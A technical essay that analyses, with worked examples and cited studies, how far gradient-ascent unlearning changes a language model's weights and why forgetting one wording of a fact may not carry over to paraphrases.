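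Since $g_\perp$ is never longer than $g$, the constraint never shortens the required change. For one retained text whose gradient has cosine $c$ with $g$, the change grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1 - c^2}$. At $c = 0.3$ it is only 5% longer, but small overlaps add up. Fifty retained texts with mutually perpendicular gradients, each with a cosine of 0.1, would make the change 41% longer, and a hundred would reduce $g_\perp$ to zero. In that case, no small change can make the forget text less likely without also affecting the retained texts.

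If the constraint fixes only the average over retained texts, the model can get worse on one text as long as it gets better on another. The method in *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) prevents this by projecting away from the gradient of every retained example in a batch. By the nested-set argument, this requires a perturbation at least as large as constraining only the average does.

Retain constraints can change carry-over in either direction. Go back to ten forms with an overlap of 0.3, and add a retained text whose gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with every one of them. It might be another fact about King. After projection, the overlap between two forms is

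$$\rho' = \frac{\rho - c^2}{1 - c^2} = \frac{0.3 - 0.25}{0.75} \approx 0.07.$$

With the constraint, breaking one text by 10 nats takes a 15% larger perturbation and lowers the other forms by only 0.67 nats instead of 3. Breaking all ten takes a perturbation 2.89 times as large as breaking one did without the constraint, up from 1.64 times. Protecting the retained text removes much of what the forms' gradients had in common, so what remains of each gradient is mostly specific to its wording.

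Suppose instead that the retained gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with the trained sentence and none with the other forms, perhaps because it repeats the sentence's stock phrasing. Then carry-over rises from 3 nats to 4. So a retain set close to the fact in content should make unlearning more tied to wording, and one that merely resembles the forget texts in style should make it less so. (GradDiff adds retain training without holding the retained texts fixed, so one would expect a weaker version of either effect.)

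In practice, projection seems to interfere little with forgetting. Zhou and colleagues added it to GradDiff on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model unlearning 1% of the TOFU authors. A score for how easily the model reproduces retained answers rose from 0.12 to 0.26, while the same score on the forgotten answers stayed at about 0.04. However, they built the protected space from a small sample of retain gradients, and in a separate test with a smaller model, a single direction worked nearly as well as 32. Protecting every retained text individually could restrict forgetting much more.

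How much unlearning has to change the weights also depends on the model. *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners* (Liang and Li, 2025) compared models from before and after "grokking", a late jump in generalisation that sometimes follows long training. The later models had less aligned forget and retain gradients, and needed fewer updates to reach the same level of forgetting. Fewer updates need not mean a smaller overall change to the weights, but lower alignment does mean that protecting the retain set adds less to that change.

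This protection is only approximate. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) shows that a projected step of size $\eta$ still changes the retain loss by an amount that is proportional to $\eta^2$ and depends on how sharply the loss curves. If the model already fits a retained text perfectly, the gradient of its loss is also zero, so the constraint does not restrict the step. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) avoids this second problem by using gradients of the model's outputs, which can be nonzero even when the loss is zero.

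### Does a list of forms add up to the fact?

Suppose that someone has found the shortest change that breaks ten forms of a fact by 10 nats each. An eleventh form, with the same overlap as the others, falls by

$$\delta\,\frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

which is 8.1 nats at an overlap of 0.3 and only 3.4 nats at 0.05. Bringing an unlisted form to 90% of the full fall would take 21 listed forms in the first case and 171 in the second. If every new wording has a surface direction of its own, no finite list completely settles the next one.

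A related limit appears in work on models that receive successive deletion requests. In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) keep later updates from disturbing earlier deletions. They store the directions of the activations that the earlier forget texts produced, and block changes that act on those directions. They prove that the model's output stays the same for any text whose activations lie entirely within the stored directions, but note that this protection does not cover paraphrases of the forgotten content.

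One could instead define the fact as the content direction $a$ and call it erased once the model has moved far enough along $a$. Erasure then takes a finite perturbation, but the definition relies on strong assumptions. Kulshreshtha and colleagues assume that the gradients of different facts are perpendicular, so unlearning one fact would never weaken another. The France and Italy example from Sondej's group contradicts this. If the forms of King's birth year share a direction with everyone else's birth year, moving along it damages every birth year, and protecting the others rules out the smallest perturbation that would break every form of King's.

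Even a change that lowered the probability of every possible form might only suppress the year, not erase it. The formula for $n$ forms therefore gives at best a lower bound on the size of the change needed for erasure, and the limit of $1/\rho$ applies only to suppression. In a real model, how much larger a change erasure needs than breaking one text depends on the actual overlaps and on how the model stores the fact, and neither can be derived from the geometry.

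## Does gradient ascent actually find the smallest change?

Premise 2 is that gradient ascent ends close to the smallest weight change that breaks the forget texts. The best theoretical support for this is a theorem about ordinary training of a much simpler model. In linear regression with more weights than training examples, infinitely many weight settings fit the data exactly, and gradient descent converges to the one closest to its starting point.

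Wu, Braverman and colleagues (2020), in *Direction Matters*, give a short proof. The model predicts $w \cdot x_i$ for example $i$, whose target is $y_i$, and the gradient of its squared error is $2x_i(w \cdot x_i - y_i)$. This is always a multiple of $x_i$, so training can only move the weights within the span of the data vectors, meaning the directions that combinations of them can reach. Write $P$ for the projection onto that span and $P_\perp$ for the projection onto everything perpendicular to it. For any exact solution $w$ and starting point $w_0$,

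$$\|w - w_0\|^2 = \|Pw - Pw_0\|^2 + \|P_\perp w - P_\perp w_0\|^2.$$

All exact solutions make the same predictions on the data, so they share the same $Pw$ and therefore the same first term. Gradient descent never moves in the perpendicular directions, so it keeps the second term at zero, and no exact solution can be closer to the starting point. Bartlett and colleagues note that the result holds for any starting point and any step size that lets training converge.

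We can apply this to unlearning by treating a language model as linear near its current weights and replacing the data vectors with the gradients of the forget texts' log-probabilities. If training had to lower each log-probability by a fixed amount and then stop, it would find the shortest change to the weights that achieves those reductions.

Gradient ascent has no target for how far each forget text's log-probability should fall. Suppose two forget texts have perpendicular loss gradients of lengths 1 and 3, and both log-probabilities must fall by at least $\delta$. The shortest change that does this has length $1.05\delta$. Gradient ascent moves along the sum of the gradients, which lowers the second log-probability nine times as fast as the first. When the first has fallen by $\delta$, the second has fallen by $9\delta$, and the change has length $3.16\delta$, three times the shortest.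 So even in a linear model, we can generally expect gradient ascent to find the shortest change only when there is a single forget text.

The theorem also describes only where training ends. In an example by Wu and colleagues with two perpendicular data vectors, full-batch gradient descent fits the longer vector first. Training on one example at a time can fit the shorter one first, if the learning rate starts high enough to make the error on the longer one oscillate. Both methods eventually reach the same solution, but stopping them early would give different results. Gradient-ascent runs always stop early because they have nothing to converge to.

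### Stopping decides the size

In ordinary training, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits shrinks as the model improves, but in gradient ascent it grows. As the correct token's probability approaches 0 and a single other token's approaches 1, the derivatives for their logits approach −1 and 1, so the length of the gradient approaches $\sqrt{2}$.

Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, prove that if ascent drives an MLP's logits to infinity, either the final layer's weights or its gradients must grow without limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, analyze a logistic model with nearly perpendicular inputs and no more forget examples than weights. Under gradient ascent, the distance from the starting weights, measured by its effect on the forget examples, grows in proportion to the number of steps. Ordinary training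 on perfectly separable data also has no finite endpoint, but the weights grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The choice of when to stop the run therefore determines how large the change is. With one text and a linear model, stopping at the first step past the threshold gives the shortest change that crosses it, to within one step, and a lower learning rate reduces that error. Running twice as long doubles the length of the change but does not alter its direction.

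Knowing when to stop is difficult. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues made Llama-2-7B-chat unlearn 1% of the TOFU authors, gradient ascent came closest to a retrained model at the sixth step, then quickly got much worse. The best stopping time varied between tasks without a clear pattern. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ascent on the TOFU forget texts with further ordinary training on the same texts. Ascent took the model further from the original than ordinary training did at every weighting of the forget loss they tried.

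Some early work deliberately kept training well past the point where the loss first rose. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) used gradient ascent to stop OPT-1.3B, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, from giving harmful answers. The loss on the forget texts passed 60 after about 200 batches, but the model kept giving harmful answers until about batch 1,000. By then it often produced only whitespace or nonsense, even in reply to ordinary questions. They recommended continuing for three to five times as many batches after the loss had become abnormally high, with extra training to protect normal answers.

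This is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of "cheapest". If the loss of 60 is an average per token, the typical probability of a token in the forget texts had fallen to about $10^{-26}$. The paper's formula sums the loss over tokens instead, which would make 60 much less extreme for a long answer. Either way, the run continued for another 800 batches after the loss had become abnormally high, so it probably ended far beyond the smallest change that would break those texts.

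But after 200 batches, the listed answers had become improbable and other harmful answers had not, which fits the idea of a form-specific solution quite well. This suggests that forgetting can stay narrow even after a large overshoot, although it doesn't test one fact in several wordings, because a harmful question has a vast number of harmful answers. In the linear picture, with a gradient overlap of 0.05, lowering one text's log-probability by 60 nats lowers another's by only 3. The direction of the change then keeps forgetting narrow, so the argument doesn't need training to stop at the smallest change.

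Yao and colleagues also observed that if the forget texts were questions and answers but the retained texts were in another format, such as passages from books, the model could take a shortcut and learn to behave differently based on the prompt's format alone. They therefore chose retained texts in the same format as the forget texts. Telling two formats apart may well take a smaller change to the weights than removing what the forget texts have in common, though Yao and colleagues did not measure the weight changes.

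### One step and many steps

A single small step of plain gradient ascent on one text is the cheapest change to first order. But the gradient usually points in a slightly different direction after each step, so the total change is a sum of steps in different directions. The shortest change $d$ that lowers the log-probability $s$ by $\delta$ must instead satisfy

$$d = -\lambda\, \nabla s(\theta + d), \qquad \lambda > 0,$$

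which is the usual Lagrange condition for minimising a length under a constraint. The whole change has to point straight against the gradient at the place where it ends. One could check this for any unlearned model by measuring the angle between its total weight change and its final gradient. A large angle would show that the change was not the shortest, but a small one would not prove that it was.

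A model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, shows why. Its score for a text is the product $uv$, as if a signal passed through two layers with one weight each, and both weights start at 1. Gradient ascent on the loss lowers both equally. Until the product reaches 0.25, this is exactly the shortest change to the weights that gives the same score.

After that, gradient ascent no longer follows the shortest change. To bring the product down to 0.01, gradient ascent lowers both weights to 0.1, a change of length 1.27. The shortest change has length 0.99 and takes one weight to about 0.01 while leaving the other at 0.99. Gradient ascent therefore moves 29% further than necessary. Its change is also less local, because it damages both layers when damaging one would have been enough. Its endpoint still satisfies the Lagrange condition.

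The equal starting weights make this an unusually bad case. When gradient ascent starts from $u = 2$ and $v = 1$ and lowers the product to zero, it moves only 3.5% further than necessary. We can't infer from these examples how large the excess is in a model with billions of weights.

### Adam and low-rank adapters

According to *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025), language-model unlearning usually uses the Adam optimiser rather than plain gradient steps. Adam divides each weight's recent average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so on the first step every weight with a clearly nonzero gradient moves by about the same amount, however large or small its gradient is.

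The table compares three ways to change two weights so that a text's log-probability falls by 1 in the linear approximation. The gradient of that log-probability is $(4, 1)$. The last column gives the effect on another form of the fact, whose gradient, $(-1, 4)$, is perpendicular to the first.

| How the weights move | Change | Euclidean length | Largest single change | Sum of absolute changes | Effect on the other form |
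|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the gradient | (−0.235, −0.059) | 0.243 | 0.235 | 0.294 | None |
| Equally, as in Adam's first step | (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.283 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Falls by 0.6 |
| Only the first weight | (−0.25, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Rises by 0.25 |

Each row is the cheapest change by one of the three measures. Adam's first step keeps the largest change to any single weight as small as possible, at the price of a Euclidean length 17% above the minimum. In a large network the difference could be much greater. If 1% of the weights shared nearly all of the gradient equally and the rest had tiny gradients, moving every weight by the same amount would make the change about ten times as long as it needed to be. (Later steps are less uniform, because gradients that keep changing sign average out.)

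The last column shows the carry-over between forms. Plain gradient ascent leaves the other form unchanged, but equal steps lower it by 0.6 for every unit that the trained text falls. Adam's rescaling takes the update outside the span of the gradients, so the proof for linear regression no longer applies. Because of this rescaling, gradient overlap alone also can't predict carry-over under Adam. If the other form's gradient had been $(1, -4)$, which is also perpendicular, that form would have become more likely.

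*Downgrade to Upgrade* reports that the choice of optimiser also affects how well unlearning holds up against later tampering with the weights. Unlearning held up better when the optimiser used less gradient information, either by compressing the gradients or by working only from loss values. This suggests that different optimisers reach different solutions, but it doesn't show which solution is smallest.

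Which solution gradient descent finds also depends on how the weights are parameterized. Bartlett and colleagues describe a version of linear regression in which each weight is the square of a trainable number. If those numbers start close to zero, gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest sum of weights (the table's third row) rather than the one with the smallest Euclidean length. Under further assumptions, a similar result holds for matrices written as products.

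Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a product of this kind. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with far fewer entries than $W_0$. The nearest solution measured in $A$ and $B$ may not be the nearest measured in the full matrix. Restricting the change to low rank, like any other constraint, can't make the smallest sufficient change smaller.

In practice, LoRA can make the change much larger. Garg and colleagues found that weights and gradients grew excessively when they ran GradDiff with LoRA, especially in the MLP layers. They fixed this by passing the product of the two adapter matrices through a bounded function such as a sine, which limits how much any entry can change.

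### Low learning rates

The strongest practical evidence that unlearning changes the weights only slightly comes from rounding them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, note that unlearning benchmarks use peak learning rates between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-5}$, compared with $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for training Llama3-8B. They argue that low rates, together with training on a retain set, keep the weights very close to their original values. Storing each weight in 4 bits may round the old and new values to the same number, which undoes the change.

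"Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization" reports that unlearned models whose training included a retain set kept 21% of the targeted knowledge on average at full precision, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. When one variant of gradient ascent was used to unlearn the Harry Potter books, the figure rose from 13% to about 89%. Such a recovery would be difficult to explain if unlearning had made large changes throughout the network.

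Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, tried to make the weight changes large enough to survive rounding. They trained LoRA adapters at learning rates of at least $10^{-4}$ and added them to the weights before rounding. For a similar variant of gradient ascent on the same books, a measure of how much the rounded model still leaks about its training data moved from −25.68 to −5.86, where zero is ideal. Both verbatim recall and knowledge of the books stayed near zero. Evidently, a model can forget the same texts through weight changes of very different sizes.

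Rounding shows that the original changes were small compared with the gaps between 4-bit values, but none of this evidence shows that they were the smallest possible. They were small partly because developers had chosen low learning rates to protect the models' other abilities, which has more to do with the developers than with gradient ascent.

A low learning rate does not guarantee a fragile change either. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that gradient ascent at a rate of $6 \times 10^{-6}$ lowered Yi-6B's score from 78.9 to zero, and that rounding the weights to 4 bits did not restore the knowledge. That rate is within the range Zhang and Wang's team describes as very small. Fragility also depends on the number of steps and on any training that pulls the weights back toward their original values.

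### A loss with a lower bound

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) tries to make the stopping time less important. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, let $r = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original. Training minimises the average over the forget set of

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + r^\beta\right),$$

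where $\beta$ is a positive constant. Unlike the gradient-ascent objective, this loss has a lower bound, at zero. The NPO gradient for each answer is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by

$$W = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}.$$

At the start $r = 1$, so $W = 1$ and the two methods take the same step. As the answer becomes less likely, $W$ shrinks towards zero. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $W$ stays close to 1 for longer and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

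NPO slows down only after an answer's probability has fallen a long way. With $\beta = 0.1$, which Abitante and colleagues take from the original work, an answer whose log-probability has fallen by 10 nats still has a weight of 0.54. After a fall of 50 nats, the weight is 0.013. These falls are less drastic for long answers, since 10 nats spread over 20 tokens is half a nat per token, but NPO still does not stop at the smallest change that breaks an answer.

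A bounded loss also may not reach a minimum at any finite weights. The NPO loss approaches zero only as the answer's probability does, so the weights can keep moving forever. In the same logistic model as before, Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that the weights' distance from their starting point under NPO grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Each tenfold increase in steps, such as from 100 to 1,000, multiplies the distance by roughly ten under gradient ascent but adds only a roughly fixed amount under NPO.

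This result assumes plain gradient steps, but their language-model experiments used AdamW, which they note is insensitive to the scale of the loss. If $W$ shrank equally for every forget text, AdamW would undo much of the slowdown by enlarging the steps. The weighting could still help by shifting the updates towards texts that the model has not yet forgotten, or towards the retain set. In their TOFU experiments, NPO reached a plateau and stayed there, but the learning rate also fell steadily after the first epoch, so the logarithmic growth may not be the main reason for the plateau.

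### Is the nearest model the right one?

Block and colleagues reject closeness to the original model as a goal of unlearning. They consider models with so many weights that many different weight settings fit the training data exactly, and define the right result of unlearning as the simplest model that fits the retained data. The original model also fits the retained data, so being close to it doesn't show that unlearning worked.

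A linear model with two weights shows the difference. Suppose the retained example requires $w_1 = 1$ and the forget example requires $w_1 + w_2 = 3$, so $w = (1, 2)$. If "simplest" means the shortest weight vector, the simplest model that fits the retained example is $(1, 0)$, which is 2 away from the original. Lowering the forget example's output from 3 to 2.5 without affecting the retained one requires a change of only 0.5. This change breaks the exact fit to the forget example but covers only a quarter of the distance to $(1, 0)$.

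They also show that loss-based unlearning can fail to start on a model that fits its data exactly, because the gradients are zero. Ascent then has no direction to follow except any random noise the method adds. Language models trained on log-loss never quite reach this state, because giving a token a probability of exactly 1 would take infinite logits. But the gradient on a well-memorised text can still be tiny, so plain gradient ascent starts slowly. Adam's rescaling largely removes this delay.

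A proof by Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, seems at first to contradict this. They show that one step of gradient ascent can bring a small network close to a state that retraining without the forgotten example might have produced. Long training on a two-class problem pushes such networks towards weights of the form

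$$\theta \approx \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta N(\theta, x_i),$$

where $N$ is the network's output, $y_i$ is the label (1 or −1), and $\lambda_i \ge 0$ measures how much example $i$ contributes. An ascent step on example $l$ moves the weights along $-y_l \nabla_\theta N(\theta, x_l)$. With the right step size, it subtracts exactly that example's term and leaves the others.

The two results are compatible because this proof uses losses that never reach zero. The gradient still points in a useful direction when it is very short, and a larger step can make up for its length. As training continues and the gradient shrinks, the required step size grows without limit. In a test on a network trained on ten examples, step sizes far from the correct one gave clearly worse results.

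The proof makes strong assumptions: the network has one hidden layer with fixed output weights, training has nearly converged, and the inputs have almost equal lengths and are almost perpendicular. With 10 examples and 100 hidden neurons, the theorem allows an inner product of at most 0.0000025 between any two inputs of roughly unit length. Unlearning counts as successful if the network's weights point in nearly the same direction as some approximate solution for the retained data. Melamed and colleagues describe this condition as necessary but not sufficient for matching a retrained network.

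Under these assumptions, the smallest change is almost the same as the correct one. In the linear version of the proof, subtracting an example's term brings the model's output on that example close to zero, so the model no longer favours either class. This is very nearly the smallest change that has this effect. Premise 4, that erasure requires a much larger change, fails here because the examples have almost nothing in common.

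Statistical dependence between the forget and retain sets can reverse the result. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) studied this case in logistic regression in *Ascent Fails to Forget*. Combining ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set moved the model steadily away from the retrained one, and it could end up further from that model than it started.

Different wordings of one fact are correlated in this way, so the two-layer proof does not cover them. The proof also defines success as removing a training example rather than a fact. A model retrained without the sentence "Stephen King was born in 1947", but with every other mention of his birth year, could still give the year. If the aim is only to remove that sentence's influence, a solution tied to its wording may be the right one.

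## When does suppressing one wording suppress another?

A step of gradient ascent on "Stephen King was born in 1947" also changes the model's answer to "When was Stephen King born?" *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) splits this kind of side effect into three factors. The paper derives the formula for ordinary fine-tuning, and only the sign changes for gradient ascent.

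Call the context that receives the training $x_u$ and the context we observe $x_o$, and suppose that each answer is a single token. After one small ascent step of size $\eta$, the log-probabilities of all tokens in $x_o$ change by

$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx \eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u).$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. $G$ is the error at the trained text, which is the model's next-token probabilities in that context with 1 subtracted from the target token's. If "1947" has a probability of 0.9 after "Stephen King was born in", its entry in $G$ is −0.1, and every other token's entry is that token's probability.

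The kernel $K$ converts this error into changes in the other context's logits. Each entry is the dot product of two gradients, one of a token's logit in $x_o$ and one of a token's logit in $x_u$. If the model used separate weights for the two contexts, every entry would be zero, and training on one context would not change the logits in the other.

$A$ is the response of the softmax in $x_o$. It takes each logit's change and subtracts the average change, weighted by the current probabilities, so raising every logit equally has no effect. (In a later thesis, Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls the three factors the prediction gap, similarity and normalisation.)

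For an answer $y_u$ in the trained context and $y_o$ in the other, the factors multiply out to

$$\Delta \log p(y_o \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, g_o \cdot g_u, \qquad g_o \cdot g_u = (e_{y_o} - p_o)^\top K\, (e_{y_u} - p_u),$$

where $g_o$ and $g_u$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, $p_o$ and $p_u$ list the model's probabilities in each context, and $e_y$ has a 1 for token $y$ and zeros elsewhere. This is the same carry-over as in the linear picture, with its ingredients separated. Gradient overlap, which is this dot product rescaled, therefore depends on what the model currently predicts in each context as well as on how closely it links the two.

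### Two answers in one context

When both answers belong to the same context, they share a fixed total probability. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.70, a synonym has 0.25 and an unrelated token has 0.05. The error is (−0.30, 0.25, 0.05). If the step acts directly on the logits, a step of size 2 changes them by −0.6, +0.5 and +0.1. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its logit's change and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the second row of the table. Repeating the step gives the later rows.

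| | Target | Synonym | Unrelated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| After one step | 0.451 | 0.484 | 0.065 |
| After two steps | 0.100 | 0.850 | 0.049 |
| After three steps | 0.004 | 0.985 | 0.012 |

In the first step, the synonym takes 94% of the probability that the target loses. Most of that gain comes from rescaling. If we lowered only the target's logit until its probability reached 0.451, the synonym would rise to 0.457 and the unrelated token to 0.092. The rest comes from gradient ascent also raising the logits of likely alternatives. From the second step on, the unrelated token loses probability too.

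This calculation doesn't involve the model's weights, so its result can't depend on how much they would have to change. A synonym can become the model's most likely answer even if erasing the fact would take just as small a weight change as suppressing the target.

Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove two parts of it for a model with fixed final vectors, where training changes only the unembedding matrix: the target always loses probability, and the most likely other token always gains it. If that token already has nearly all the probability, every other token loses some. The trend is stronger when the target is already unlikely, as it is late in a gradient-ascent run. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same simplified model, on the grounds that several of its predictions also appear in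 real fine-tuning.

Ren and Sutherland's own evidence comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response to a prompt over another. In models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the rejected response became less likely, as intended, but so did the preferred response and nearly every other response they tracked. The exception was the text made up of the model's most likely token at each position, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs in one run. Rephrasings of the rejected response also became less likely, though more slowly than the response itself, so there was some carry-over between wordings as well as squeezing.

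However, the most likely alternative may not be a synonym. After "Stephen King was born in", it might be "Portland", "September" or a wrong year. Probability would then move to a different fact or to a mistake, and the squeezing effect would not help preserve the answer "1947".

### The same answer in another context

In Ren and Sutherland's simplified model, the kernel between two contexts is a single number, the dot product of their final vectors. This makes it easy to calculate how the same ascent step affects a second context. The table gives the kernel as a fraction of its value within the trained context. In the second context, the remaining probability is split between the same two other tokens.

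| Kernel | Target's probability before | Target's probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The last row has the strongest link and almost the smallest fall. The logits change by exactly as much as in the top row, but the answer's initial probability was so high that the change barely lowers it. (In this row, the synonym starts at 0.008 and the unrelated token at 0.002.) A fact can therefore survive in another wording because its initial probability is especially high in that wording, even if both wordings rely on the same weights. Further steps would eventually remove this advantage.

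In the simplified model, suppressing "1947" in the sentence would leave the multiple-choice answer, B, almost unchanged. This is because A, B, C and D are all very unlikely continuations of "Stephen King was born in", so their entries in the error are almost zero. This fits the ORT and UGBench results, in which forgetting carried over less well when the answer tokens changed. But real unlearning also changes the earlier layers, where a kernel entry can link "1947" in one context to "B" in another.

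Few researchers have measured the kernel in a real language model. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, did so while training models to refuse harmful requests. The models also began refusing harmless requests that sounded similar, such as how to kill a Python process. The kernel between the harmful requests and the similar harmless ones was large and stayed fairly stable throughout training. When Lu and colleagues trained the models beforehand to represent the two kinds of request differently, fewer refusals spread to harmless ones.

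The lookalikes share words with the harmful prompts but not intent, which suggests that the kernel partly follows wording. A paraphrase has the same meaning in different words, so its kernel with the original could be small. Lu and colleagues measured only the overall size of the kernel, which ignores the signs of its entries and so can't show whether one text's probability would rise or fall with another's. They also trained with ordinary gradient descent and studied only the first token of each response.

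### Following the lost probability

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* tested whether unlearning moves probability to other versions of the forgotten answer. The researchers collected the original model's likely responses to TOFU questions using beam search, which builds several responses at once and keeps the most probable. They split these into the most likely 20%, the next 40% and the remaining 40%, and had another language model judge how close each response was in meaning to the forgotten answer. The most likely responses were the closest in meaning.

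They then tracked the three groups while making a model forget 10% of the TOFU authors. Under both GA and NPO, the most likely responses at first gained probability as the listed answers lost it. The gain lasted under NPO, but under GA, continued training damaged the model so badly that these responses lost probability too. One GA model answered every question by repeating "always". GA can therefore suppress rephrased answers if it runs long enough, but only by severely damaging the model.

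In one example, the original answer was that an invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, typically writes her books in English. NPO lowered the average probability of that answer's tokens from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still replied, "She mainly writes in English."

The squeezing effect involves competition within a single context, so it can explain only part of this reply. The original answer begins with the author's name, and once training made that opening unlikely, "She" could take its place. But the model still produced "English" after "She mainly writes in", even though training had pushed down the same word after the original opening. That suppression must have carried over only weakly from one opening to the other.

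The study proposes two remedies. The sequence-level version samples whole responses from the model and adds them to the forget set. The token-level version suppresses the listed token together with the model's own top $k$ predictions at that position. Let $p$ be the model's probabilities, $e$ the vector with a 1 for the listed token, and $q$ the probabilities of the top $k$ tokens, rescaled to add up to one. With a mixing weight $\lambda$, the token-level method pushes the logits along

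$$p - (1-\lambda)\,e - \lambda\, q.$$

When the top $k$ tokens hold nearly all the probability, $q$ is almost the same as $p$, and the expression becomes $(1-\lambda)(p - e)$, which is ordinary gradient ascent with a smaller step. A penalty proportional to each token's current probability cancels out, so it should barely reduce squeezing in a confident model. The paper's option of flattening $q$ first would avoid the problem.

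The token-level method scored much better than GradDiff, which is the same method with $\lambda = 0$. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model forgetting 10% of the authors, a combined score for forgetting and preserved ability rose from 0.50 to 0.63. Part of the gain may have come from weakening the forget term relative to the retain term rather than from suppressing synonyms.

The sequence-level method scored 0.64, compared with 0.63 for NPO and 0.65 for a model retrained without the authors. When the model had to forget only 5% of the authors, the method led NPO by more, 0.60 to 0.53. Both of its scores come from combining sampled responses with the token-level loss. Adding sampled responses to the plain GA loss gave 0.52 in the 10% setting, hardly better than GradDiff. Models that had unlearned with the method also sometimes drifted into nonsense, as a smaller one did when asked which language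 Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in.

### The order of earlier training

The kernel, which the argument so far takes as given, depends on the model's weights and therefore on how the model learned the texts. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, studied what happens when models learn the same data in different orders and then unlearn part of it.

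Their theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than examples. Two copies of a model learn datasets A and B in opposite orders, with a penalty at each stage for moving far from the previous weights. Both then run gradient ascent on the squared error of the same $k$ forget examples, whose inputs are the rows of a matrix $X$. If $\Delta_t$ is the difference between the two copies' weights after $t$ steps,

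$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k} X^\top X\right)^t \Delta_0.$$

The forget examples' target values cancel because they are the same for both copies. Training never moves the weights perpendicular to the forget inputs, so the perpendicular part of $\Delta_0$ does not change. Any part within their span grows exponentially. Yu and colleagues show that the copies' predictions on new data eventually differ so much that at most one copy can match a model retrained without the forget examples.

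The exponential growth depends on the squared error, whose gradient grows with the error. The gradient of a language model's log-loss with respect to the logits is bounded, so we should not expect the same rate of divergence.

The part of the weights that ascent doesn't change matters more for other wordings than for the forget input. Suppose the forget input is $(1, 0)$ and another wording of it is $(0.6, 0.8)$. One copy of the model has weights $(1, 0)$ and a second has $(1, 1)$. Both predict 1 for the forget input, but for the other wording they predict 0.6 and 1.4. If ascent lowers the first weight by 1 in both copies, the prediction for the other wording falls to 0 in the first copy and to 0.8 in the second, which is still more than half of its original output.

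But both predictions fell by the same 0.6. In a linear model, the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs, and no training history can change it. So the theorem explains why two models can reach different solutions, but not why suppression would carry over to another wording in one model and not in the other. That difference requires a kernel that changes with the weights, or a softmax.

In their main language-model experiments, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four datasets. One dataset taught the models to refuse unsafe requests, and its place in the training order varied from first to last. They then made each model unlearn the refusals. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the refusals had come last. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability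 of the refusal and 20 rephrasings by 14.9 when the refusals had come first, but by only 2.9 when they had come last.

In two of the Llama models, training orders that gave nearly identical initial predictions still led to different results. The error and the softmax response depend only on the model's predictions, so this suggests that the difference came from the kernel. The evidence isn't conclusive, because predictions with similar average log-likelihoods can still differ in the probabilities of individual tokens. These runs also used AdamW, so they don't follow the three-factor formula exactly.

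### Two phrasings, six orders

In a smaller experiment using plain gradient steps, Yu and colleagues directly tested whether suppressing one wording suppresses another. They wrote 40 unsafe prompts with three responses each. Two responses, U and C, agreed to help in different words, and the third, R, refused. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on the three sets of responses one after another, in each of the six possible orders, and then ran gradient ascent on U alone for 20 epochs.

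Forgetting counted as superficial if only U became unlikely, and as deep if both U and C fell below R. The results began to separate after the fifth epoch and were clear by the tenth.

| Training order | Forgetting |
|---|---|
| R, C, U | Superficial |
| C, R, U | Superficial |
| R, U, C | Superficial |
| C, U, R | Superficial |
| U, C, R | Deep |
| U, R, C | Deep |

Forgetting was deep only in the two orders that began with U. The model may have built C on top of what it had learned from U, so that removing U damaged both. But the pattern could also be a coincidence, because any two of the six orders chosen at random have a 60% chance of sharing a response in the same position. The paper reports no repeat runs of this experiment.

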